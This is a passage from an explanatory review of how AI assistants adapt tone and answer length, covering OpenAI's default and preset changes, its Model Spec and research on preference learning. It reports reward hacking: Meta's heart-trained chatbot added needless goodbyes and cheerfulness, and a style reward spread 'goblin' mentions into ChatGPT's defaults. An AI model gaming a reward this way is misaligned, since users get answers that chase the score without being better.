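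On 19 December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that users can set each to more, less or default. In November OpenAI had said it was also experimenting with a control for conciseness, but the December set did not include one. Someone who wants shorter answers can pick the Efficient preset, which changes more than length, or write a custom instruction. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the limit on those instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paid and education accounts.

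OpenAI continued to change the default after it gave users a choice of personalities. The table lists the main changes recorded in its release notes up to the end of October 2026.

| Date | Change to default answers |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is more conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 is more conversational and adapts its tone better to context |
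| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 is more measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 has fewer caveats and less "overly declarative" phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 has fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 is tighter, with fewer emoji and needless follow-up questions |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 gives fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 uses less templated formatting |
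| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 is more focused, at first for paying users |
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 chooses between text, visuals and interactive elements |

Some of these revisions fix behavior that hardly anyone would defend, such as ending answers with a teaser. Few users can have wanted that, so it was right to change the default rather than add a setting to turn teasers off.

The changes in warmth and length look more like the cycle described earlier, in which each new default attracts the opposite complaint. Users found GPT-5 too cold, then complained that the more conversational GPT-5.1 was "oddly overfamiliar", and some found GPT-5.2 rude. In August 2025 users complained about short answers, and by May 2026 OpenAI was cutting long ones. But most of these changes also involved a new model, and different people may have complained each time. The pattern is consistent with users having divided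 preferences, but it doesn't prove that the same fixed preferences caused every round of complaints.

### When a preset changed the default

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which training for a preset affected everyone, although a preset should change the assistant only for those who choose it. While looking into the complaints about overfamiliarity, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The word was most common in the preset by then called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

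The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures became more common in answers with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it.

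Later training probably spread the habit, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy preset, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress such mentions there.

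This is better evidence than the release history because OpenAI tracked the same model with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, though it did not report a matching run without the reward. Occasional mentions of goblins do little harm, but a preset's warmth or brevity could spread to the default in the same way. Developers who train a model to adapt therefore need to keep measuring how it behaves when users haven't asked for a particular style.

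Changing a default can also have unintended effects. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning, because users preferred faster answers. It also mistakenly shortened the Extended setting, which some users had chosen because they wanted more reasoning, and did not restore it until 4 February. In June 2025 the company had withdrawn a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The new version was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected more content flags. It is unclear whether the change in length caused them.

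### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published a randomised test of training on pooled feedback from real users, but OpenAI has published no such test for its April update. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the hearts that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. That is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often.

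The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. The model received up to ten turns of the conversation but no record of who the user was. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a satisfied user who didn't react looked the same as an annoyed one. The model was still good at predicting reactions to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier releases, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often people gave hearts.

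The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight the heart reward had. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
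| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

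The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a feature that accompanies good answers without making them good.

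The goodbyes explain little of the gain. If answers with "bye" kept getting hearts at twice the normal rate, the additional 2.1% of answers containing it would raise the total number of hearts by about 2%, out of a 28% increase. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone, and the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The results can't show whether someone who wanted a quick fact found the cheerfulness tiresome, because a count of hearts doesn't measure mild irritation.

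The researchers kept length almost constant by checking, before training, that the reward model's scores had little correlation with it. Nobody had thought to make the same check for goodbyes, though a developer can do so for any feature they know how to measure.

Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness. That might stop the needless farewells, but it would not settle how cheerful the default should be, because a cheerful answer and a plain one can be equally helpful.

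### Comparing a new default with a choice of tone

OpenAI usually changed the default and offered new controls at the same time, so its releases can't show which did more for users. GPT-5.1, for example, brought a more conversational default, new presets and better compliance with custom instructions on the same day. Comparing people who chose a preset with people who didn't would not separate these effects either, because people who look for a setting probably already care more about tone.

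If few people use the controls, the default still decides what most users get. Technology columnist Komando (2026) writes in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people have never opened them. The Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of responses, though Friendly or Efficient may be much more popular.

Low use also makes controls look less useful in an A/B test. Suppose 5% of users change a setting and their satisfaction rises by one point out of ten, while the other 95% notice nothing. Average satisfaction rises by 0.05. If a warmer default instead raises satisfaction by half a point for 60% of users and lowers it by half a point for the other 40%, the average rises by 0.1. A company that looks only at averages would prefer the warmer default, even though it makes 40% of users less satisfied and the controls harm nobody.

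A fairer test would randomly assign users to the old default or a warmer one and show half of each group the tone controls when they first open the app. The company would survey a random sample from each of the four resulting groups after a week and again after a few months, then report both the average result and how many people were worse off. It would separately check whether the assistant still corrected users who were wrong. If warmth helped some people and annoyed others, but the annoyance mostly disappeared among those who had seen the controls, the company could keep the warmer default and make the controls easier to find.

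## Adapting through instructions and system prompts

A tone control or a custom instruction only adds text to the model's input. That text changes the answer only if the model has learned to act on it.

### From "keep it short" to a shorter answer

Suppose a user types "keep it short" into ChatGPT's custom instructions and later asks why bread dough has to rest. The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on both the stored instruction and the question. The answer ends when the model generates a special "stop" token, so the instruction works partly by making that token more likely wherever the answer could end.

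In a simplified version of this process, every sentence has 20 words and the model stops after each sentence with a fixed probability. At 8%, the average answer is 12.5 sentences, or 250 words. If "keep it short" raises the probability to 20%, the average falls to five sentences, or 100 words. Real models also leave out asides and plan ahead, so their answers vary much less in length than this version implies. But they have no built-in word counter, which is one reason "under 100 words" sometimes produces 115.

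Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also set a verbosity parameter, which the company introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its values are low, medium (the default) and high. Explicit instructions take precedence over the parameter. If a user asks for a five-paragraph essay, the model should write five paragraphs at any verbosity, though the paragraphs may be longer or shorter. The parameter differs from a cap on output tokens, which cuts off any answer that reaches it. According to OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5, the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, set verbosity to low to keep the model's messages to users brief, and wrote a prompt telling it to be verbose in the code itself.

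The effect of an instruction also depends on the default. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model writes more concisely by default than its predecessors, so OpenAI suggests that developers revisit prompts that contain "be concise". If "be concise" cuts an answer by 40%, it turns 250 words into 150. After an update that lowers the default to 150 words, the same instruction produces 90. A developer who changes the default for everyone therefore also changes the answers received by people who had already adjusted it to their liking. An instruction like "about 150 words" means the same before and after the update.

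### Training on stated preferences

Open models released before mid-2024 were often poor at following system prompts unlike those in their training. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park et al., 2024) suggests that this was because developers had typically trained them with one generic message, such as "You are a helpful assistant". A message that is the same in every example doesn't help predict which answer is right, so training doesn't teach the model to use it.

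The researchers took about 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo invent three sets of preferences for each, starting from 107 descriptions of their own that covered style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then turned each set into a system message and wrote an answer to suit it. For a request for a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer, one system message described a tutor whose readers know the basics and like to see several solutions. The answer gave a one-line function followed by a more informative one. Because each request appears with three different answers, a model can predict the right one only by using the system message.

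The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model called Janus on the resulting 197,000 examples. People then compared its answers with those of other models on 921 new pairs of message and request. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, a model of the same size and family, and in 66.4% of those with GPT-4. Lee and colleagues also trained versions on different data, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the results:

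| Training data | Fit to the system message (1 to 5) | General helpfulness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generally helpful answers, no message | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generally helpful answers, generic default message | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| Tailored answers, no message | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Tailored answers with their messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Training on tailored answers improved the fit by 0.13 points even when the model never saw the messages they were tailored to, and including the messages added another 0.16. Just under half of the gain therefore came from better answers in general, and the rest from learning to use the messages. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the training answers, so it may have favoured models that imitate it.

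Janus wrote longer answers than the models it was compared with because the tailored answers it was trained on were long. Training meant to improve adaptation had also changed its default answer length, and some of the human judges may have liked the longer answers. But length doesn't fully explain Janus's results, since it scored 26.9% on a separate test of general helpfulness that corrects for length, compared with 17.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

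An older approach uses numbers instead of written instructions. In SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, people first rate answers on several attributes. *HelpSteer* (2023) is a dataset of such ratings, with verbosity among the attributes rated from 0 to 4. A model learns to predict the ratings, then labels a much larger collection of existing answers. The main model trains on requests with these labels attached, so it learns what an answer with a verbosity of 1 looks like. Afterwards, a developer can request that value directly.

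Training on labelled examples doesn't guarantee that an answer will match the requested label, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, therefore defines a target using Bayes' rule:

probability of an answer given the label ∝ probability of the answer × probability that it would earn the label

Suppose a model writes 100-word answers 20% of the time and 400-word answers otherwise, and that raters would label 90% of the short answers and 5% of the long ones "low verbosity". When a developer requests low verbosity, the probability of a short answer should be 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 82%. Training uses several answers sampled from the original SteerLM model to bring the new model closer to these probabilities. The new model still gives some long answers because the original usually wrote long ones and raters label a few of those "low verbosity".

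Numerical scores are easy to set but cover only the attributes that the developer chose in advance. A sentence such as "short for work, longer for recipes" can express a condition that a verbosity score can't, but the model has to interpret it. Using scores can also degrade the text. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared methods on dialogue, and its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it low probability. That version gathered training answers differently from the original, so the problem may not be general.

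### What a user may override

A model that can follow any stated preference still needs rules about which ones to follow. In OpenAI's ranking of instructions, a hint from the user can change an answer's style but not its objectivity. A user who types clipped messages from a phone may therefore get shorter answers without asking, but one who keeps praising one political party should not get answers slanted towards it. OpenAI's reason is that a change in factual stance should be visible, and that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also commits never to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

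The revision of 29 October 2026 kept this distinction. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on a guess about what they would like to hear. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain adjustable defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

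A new section, "Consider context carefully", covers how the model should use memories, files and earlier chats. KIberblick quotes its central rule that the model should not use context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit against the chance that the information is out of date, misunderstood or wrong for the audience. The section also distinguishes what a user has stated from what the model has inferred. If someone asks why an answer was so short, the model should accurately explain how it used their stored preferences. It must not claim to have deleted a preference unless it knows it has.

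The right length also depends on the audience. In OpenAI's example about privacy, a user once mentioned being pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when drafting a message to her colleagues. Similarly, someone who likes terse answers has not said how long a letter of condolence should be, because that letter is for another reader.

Earlier versions of the Model Spec described the assistant's default style in more detail. One had a section called "Be approachable" on a warm, empathetic conversational style and another on formatting, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarises. OpenAI has since retired most of this guidance, which is consistent with its argument in March that some written rules make up for limits in a model's intelligence. But it also argued then that publishing the intended behaviour helps people tell whether something a model does is a bug or a feature.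 With less written guidance on style, users who think a 600-word answer about dough is too long have fewer published standards to hold the company to.

The developer also decides what counts as style. Mowshowitz objects that the October revision cut back "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of deleting style guidance. Both had been whole sections at the same level as truthfulness, and he doesn't consider loving humanity a matter of style.

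OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI also wants its models to look beyond literal instructions to what people intend. This helps when a user with "keep it short" in their settings asks for a complete packing list, since leaving out half the items would follow the setting but defeat the purpose of the list. It also gives the model more opportunity to misjudge what someone wants. To address this, the Spec passage Mowshowitz quotes says the model may raise considerations a user might care about on reflection, but shouldn't treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made.

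Anthropic's 2026 constitution has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) adjust the defaults within those limits, and users adjust further within what the operator allows. A user can ask Claude to swear, to give harsh feedback without softening it, or to stop suggesting professional help when there are no signs of risk. Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock a behavior than with those that ask for more caution, though requests about length usually do neither.

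The two companies differ most on truthfulness. OpenAI treats it as a strong default that an explicit instruction can change, while Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions and exclude role-play and persuasive essays that a user has requested. Anthropic also describes an instruction as context that changes which action is best, but not the standards Claude uses to judge actions. Both approaches should lead to the same answer when a user says "keep it short".

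### How well models comply

Models follow length requests better for short texts than for long ones. In *LIFEBench* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words, in English and Chinese. Most models came reasonably close to the requested length for short texts but did much worse beyond a certain point. Reasoning models did best, better than even models designed for long texts. The users in the running example want 50 to 900 words, a range in which models mostly comply.

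How easily a system prompt can shift a model's expressed personality and opinions depends on the direction of the shift. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) added statements of principle to a model's system prompt, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work". They then asked whether the model would make other statements expressing the same trait or view, or the opposite one. More principles generally moved the answers further, and more advanced models needed fewer. But the models often leaned one way to begin with and were easier to push in one direction than the other. On some traits, some models completely resisted being pushed in one direction.

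Part of this asymmetry comes from the researchers' index, which measures how far the answers move as a share of the distance between the two extremes. If a model takes one side 70% of the time without prompting, it can move at most 30 points further towards that side but 70 points away from it, so the index can reach only 0.3 in one direction and 0.7 in the other, even if the model follows its instructions perfectly. This limit doesn't explain outright resistance, however. The test covered six small models from 2024 and relied on yes-or-no answers, which can exaggerate a failure to adapt, as the experiments on one-sided training showed.

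Models can also stop following instructions as a conversation goes on. Siyan Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PrefEval, a set of 3,000 pairs, each containing a user's stated preference and a question whose obvious answer would violate it. They put unrelated conversation between the two. After only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, most models respected the preference less than 10% of the time unless they were reminded of it. The preferences mostly concerned content, such as food and travel, rather than response length.

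Neither LIFEBench nor PrefEval covers the models of late 2026. The PairPref results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest the opposite failure, since those models applied a stored preference even where it no longer made sense. But PairPref supplied the preference with the request, so it doesn't show whether newer models would remember one from ten turns earlier. A product can avoid much of this forgetting by adding the user's custom instructions to every input.

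An instruction may lose force even when the model still has it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace this to the fact that a model receives instructions and ordinary text through the same channel. In effect, the model infers what kind of text it is writing from everything it has read:

probability of the next token = sum over kinds of text of (probability of the token in that kind × probability of that kind, given everything so far)

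Suppose a user says "keep it short", and the model then puts the odds of a terse style at 9 to 1. The user then pastes in four long, rambling passages, each twice as likely to appear in a conversation with long answers as in one with terse answers. The odds fall to 9 to 16, which gives the terse style a probability of 36%.

Castillo and colleagues gave their model a separate channel for control. During pretraining, a second network received labels describing the upcoming passage, such as its topics or manner, from a vocabulary of 844 features. The main network could read this channel, but the text could not alter it. The three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, responded more strongly to steering than Pythia-2.8B, a comparable open model, did to prompts. It was competitive with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and it resisted adversarial text that defeated the prompts and other steering methods. The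 labels describe a passage of about 256 tokens, so they suit tone or subject better than the total length of an answer. A channel that text can't override would also give more power to whoever controls it. If only the developer could write to it, a user's request for a longer answer might have less effect than it does now.

### Changing one behaviour and keeping the rest

A developer can also train a single instruction into the weights, which saves repeating it in every prompt. It is hard, though, to keep the model from applying the instruction where it doesn't belong. Stephan and colleagues give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which should not affect a birthday message. Their method, C3PO (Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization), needs only that one sentence from the user and builds the training data from it.

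GPT-4 writes requests where the feedback applies and others that only look related, and an existing dataset supplies unrelated ones. The model being trained answers them all as it normally would, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback. Training combines DPO, which teaches the model to prefer the revised answers to the originals, with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches it to keep its original answers to all other requests.

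The first goal alone can overshoot. In this setup, the best solution for an in-scope request is

trained probability ∝ original probability^(1 − β) × revised probability^β

where β is again the strength of training (the inverse of the paper's β). Suppose the model writes short answers 20% of the time originally and 80% of the time when revising. At β = 1, training reproduces the revised behaviour, with 80% short answers. At β = 2, short answers rise to 98%. Nothing in this formula determines what happens to requests outside the training data, and that is why the method needs the second goal.

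Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback on Mistral 7B Instruct, half of them written by people and half by GPT-4. They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied and how much its behaviour changed where it didn't. An ideal method would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
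|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning, with original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed behaviour elsewhere more than any method except DPO, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the feedback selectively. C3PO kept 83% of the prompt's improvement with 30% of its unwanted change. The paper's headline figure, a 30% reduction in overgeneralisation, is more modest than these averages suggest. DPO, which lacks C3PO's second goal of holding other behaviour constant, did worse on both measures, so adding that goal didn't make the model worse at learning the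 feedback.

The method can also combine requests. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights for each of two pieces of feedback, then added the two sets together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both pieces of feedback almost as well as it had followed each one alone. These tests combined only two requests at a time, whereas a real user might express hundreds of preferences over a year.

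GPT-4 decided where each piece of feedback applied, both in training and in the tests. The results therefore show that a model can learn limits on where feedback applies, but not that the user would have chosen the same limits as GPT-4. When a request like "keep it short" doesn't say where it applies, no training method can recover that information. Mistral 7B is a small model, and a stronger one might judge scope better from the prompt alone, though PairPref gives little reason to assume that stronger models have solved the problem.

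### People who never change a setting

If most users never open the settings, a better default might do more good than any number of controls.

Research on other defaults supports this objection. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% under the new rule, against 49% among comparable employees who had been required to sign up. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the company's default contribution rate of 3%, including some who would probably have saved more without a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though effects varied a lot across settings. Defaults tend to have more influence when people take them as a recommendation or see them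 as the status quo.

Users may be more likely to change a default answer length than a default pension plan, because they see the result within seconds and can change it with two words in the chat, without opening a menu. Many PRISM participants asked for longer or shorter answers at some point, so people who don't change settings may still make requests in conversation. But an answer that is somewhat too long is such a small nuisance that many people will put up with it every day. A product's system prompt avoids this problem for that product's audience, because users don't have to ask.

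In *Deciding by Default* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three ways to deal with inertia. A single default rule works well when people want much the same thing or when choosing is a burden. Active choice, which requires people to state a preference, is better when they differ and know what they want. A personalised default, which gives each person a different starting point, could suit a varied population without asking anyone to choose. But it requires accurate information about people, and it can threaten their privacy and narrow what they learn to want.

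By these criteria, "Jupiter" is a good default answer for everyone who asks for the largest planet, whereas users might be given a choice about explanations of bread dough. But questions can annoy users. Suppose that, in the invented population where half want 100 words and half want 400, a question annoys users as much as an answer that is 200 words off. A default of 250 words misses by 150 each time, so asking is worthwhile only if the reply applies to at least two answers. If the assistant already has a signal that is 90% accurate, its average miss is only 30 words, and the reply must apply to at least seven answers. If instead 80% of users want 400 words and that is the default, the average miss is 60 words and the reply must apply to at least four, but those 80% would have to answer the question only to get the length they were already getting.

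Those figures depend on people knowing their preference before they see an answer and keeping it across tasks. Replies to a sign-up question such as "How long do you like your answers?" are a weak guide because people may not know yet, and their preference may change with the task. The assistant can instead give a short answer and let anyone who wants more ask for it. Users who want 400 words then have to send one more message, while those who want 100 are not inconvenienced unless the answer ends with an offer to continue, which can become annoying.

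Under the October Spec, an assistant should decide whether to ask the user based on how serious a mistake would be. In an example KIberblick reports, an agent that pays a user's bills automatically should stop and check if the payee's bank details have changed. If an assistant guesses wrong about response length, the user only has to send one more message, so the assistant should usually just guess.

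## Learning the preferences of individual users

An assistant can better guess what someone wants if it has information about them. If a person has preferred the shorter of two answers nine times out of ten, the assistant can answer their question about bread dough in 100 words without first asking how long the answer should be. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides personalization methods into those that train the model and those that influence a finished model as it writes. The survey notes that one person's interactions often provide too little data to learn much from, so it can help to use data from people with similar tastes.

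| Method | What the model receives | What a new user must supply | Before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Text about the user | A sentence about what they like, or a few comparisons for another model to summarise | The ordinary default |
| User embedding | Numbers learned for that user | Comparisons, followed by more training | A generic embedding learned from everyone |
| Inferred user type | An estimate of what kind of user this is | About two to eight comparisons | An estimate based on users in general |
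| Activation steering | A change to its internal activity | A slider setting, a few comparisons or past texts | The ordinary default |

With every method, a user who has supplied no information gets some version of the default, so an assistant still needs a good default even when its personalisation is good.

### A written profile

Most commercial products personalise by adding text to the model's input, as ChatGPT does with custom instructions and memory. A new user can write "I like short answers" and see the effect at once. If a user writes no instructions, another model can write a profile of their preferences based on their past choices.

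Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, trained a model to write such profiles. It was a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and on three of their four datasets it saw four to eight comparisons from each user. Training had four steps:

1. The model writes eight candidate profiles of the same user.
2. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, receives each profile together with a question on which the user has chosen between two answers.
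3. A profile earns more reward the more it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
4. Reinforcement learning makes profiles with high rewards more likely.

Suppose the second model rates a 100-word and a 400-word answer as equally likely, and the user chose the 100-word one. A profile saying that the user values clear and accurate answers would leave the odds about even, because it fits almost anybody. A profile saying that the user wants a few sentences might make the short answer four times as likely as the long one, so it would score higher.

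The reward had no term for profile length, but profiles became much shorter. On ELIX, a dataset of explanations for readers at five levels of education, their average length fell from 536 tokens to 53. One profile listed "child-centric language and simple definitions" as a preference.

GPT-4o tested the profiles by comparing answers written with and without them. It had access to each simulated user's persona from the dataset, which the profile-writing model did not. The table gives the share of comparisons won against answers written with no information about the user.

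| Information in the prompt | ELIX | Reviews (sentiment and conciseness) | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's comparisons, unprocessed | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Profile from the untrained model | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| Profile from the trained model | 64% | 81% | 55% |

On role-play, answers were worse with the untrained profiles or the unprocessed comparisons than with no information about the user. Shortening the untrained profiles on ELIX didn't help, so the gain came from what the trained profiles contained.

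A written profile also works with models that had no part in the training. Across eight of them, the trained profiles won 71% of comparisons on ELIX, against 63% for unprocessed comparisons. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did at least as well with the unprocessed comparisons, so more capable models may benefit less from the profiles.

POPI assumes that a user's preferences stay the same from one question to the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried writing a new profile for each question, but this raised the average win rate on ELIX only from 71% to 72%. The test was unlikely to show a large benefit because each simulated user had one fixed persona. A new profile for each question might help more for a person who wants short answers about baking and long ones about mortgages.

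### A learned user embedding

A profile can only contain what someone has put into words. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) store preferences as numbers instead. Their framework, P-RLHF, gives each user an embedding of ten "soft tokens", which the model processes before the question as if they were words, although they don't correspond to any actual words. Training adjusts these embeddings and the model's weights together.

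In one version, a user's embedding is a generic embedding plus a personal offset. In another, it is a mixture of 10 or 100 components that all users share. One person's mixture might be 70% a component for terse answers and 30% a component for technical ones. Because the components are shared, the model can learn the preferences of someone who has given few ratings by using data from people who chose similarly.

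The training method, P-DPO, extends DPO. For each comparison, it calculates the score gap that the model's probabilities imply between the preferred and the rejected answer:

m = (1/β) × ln(trained odds of the preferred answer / starting odds)

As before, β is the strength of training. The method calculates *m* twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with the generic one, and combines the results:

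loss = −α × ln σ(m with user's embedding) − (1 − α) × ln σ(m with generic embedding)

Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m) is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring one answer to another, and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The first term trains adaptation by treating each comparison as evidence about the person who made it, while the second trains the default by treating the same comparison as evidence about people in general.

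Suppose seven of ten users always prefer the longer answer and three always prefer the shorter. The generic term is fit to all ten users, so its loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being preferred. As in ordinary DPO, strong training would make almost every default answer long. The user-specific term avoids the conflict between users because each user's own choices are consistent.

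Li and colleagues ran this experiment with summaries of Reddit posts. They took ten real annotators, replaced their choices with simulated ones in the same seven-to-three split, and set α to 0.5. With the generic embedding, the model's summaries were longer than before training and about as long as those from ordinary DPO. The model wrote long summaries for the seven annotators in the majority and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

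The researchers had predicted the empty summaries and counted them as a success. If someone always prefers the shorter of two texts, the implied score gap is unlimited, so no KL penalty can offset it and the best text is a blank one. No real user wants a blank summary, but a preference for shorter text doesn't specify a length. To learn that someone wants 100 words, the model also needs comparisons in which they reject a 50-word text. A user can provide the target length in one message by writing "about 100 words".

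For a new user, the method uses the generic embedding and any text the user has written about themselves. To get their own embedding, the user must make comparisons and wait for the developer to train on them, so the method is poorly suited to requests that should take effect right away.

### A user type inferred from a few comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids retraining for each new user. *Variational preference learning* (VPL) treats the differences between users as a hidden variable, *z*. An encoder network estimates *z* from a few of a user's comparisons between answers. The reward model then scores answers using both the question and *z*, and a developer can train an assistant that also receives *z*.

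An assistant could learn a user's preference from a few choices. In a simplified case, half of users prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and everyone picks the length they prefer 80% of the time. Before a new user has chosen anything, the probability that they prefer short answers is 50%. It rises to 80% after they choose one short answer, 94% after two and 98% after three. A choice between a correct answer and a wrong one would leave it at 50%, since both groups would choose the correct answer. In simulated robot tasks, VPL did as well with half as many comparisons when the most informative ones were picked.

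VPL doesn't need anyone to define the groups beforehand. Training favours estimates of *z* that help predict a user's other choices and penalises estimates that differ from the distribution of *z* across all users.

To test VPL on language, Poddar, Wan and colleagues simulated one user who judged answers by helpfulness and another who judged by honesty, and kept only the pairs of answers on which the two disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 2 predicted 47% of the users' choices, and VPL predicted 76%. With four simulated users and a smaller model, GPT-2, the ordinary model predicted 53% and VPL 61%. When the researchers reversed a random half of the comparisons that VPL read, which left it no information about the user, it did about as well as the ordinary model. The tests covered only the reward models, so they don't show how an assistant trained this way would answer.

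The method can also fail without an obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward model sometimes learns to ignore *z*. The model also receives the question and the answer, which may be enough to predict the popular choice, while a few noisy comparisons are hard to learn from. Training then produces a system that appears personalised but scores answers the same way for everyone.

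They test for this by taking a user's comparisons and swapping every winner with its loser. Someone who always chose the shorter answer then appears to always choose the longer one. A working encoder gives the original and swapped users opposite values of *z*, while a failed one gives both the same value. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, an encoder based on a three-billion-parameter Llama passed and one based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama failed. Kim and Kim's method trains the encoder to give swapped users opposite values, which reduced the problem and improved predictions.

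### Activation steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Activation steering* adds something to them and leaves the weights and the prompt alone:

steered activation = activation + strength × direction

Researchers find a direction by collecting two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as suggestions for cheap gifts and for luxurious ones, and looking for the pattern that separates the model's activations on the two sets. A positive strength pushes answers towards one end, a negative strength towards the other, and zero leaves the default unchanged.

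Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tested steering on five small open models. When asked what to take on a family camping trip, a model steered towards luxury recommended a safari-style tent. Within a moderate range, stronger steering generally produced more of the intended trait, but steering too strongly degraded the text.

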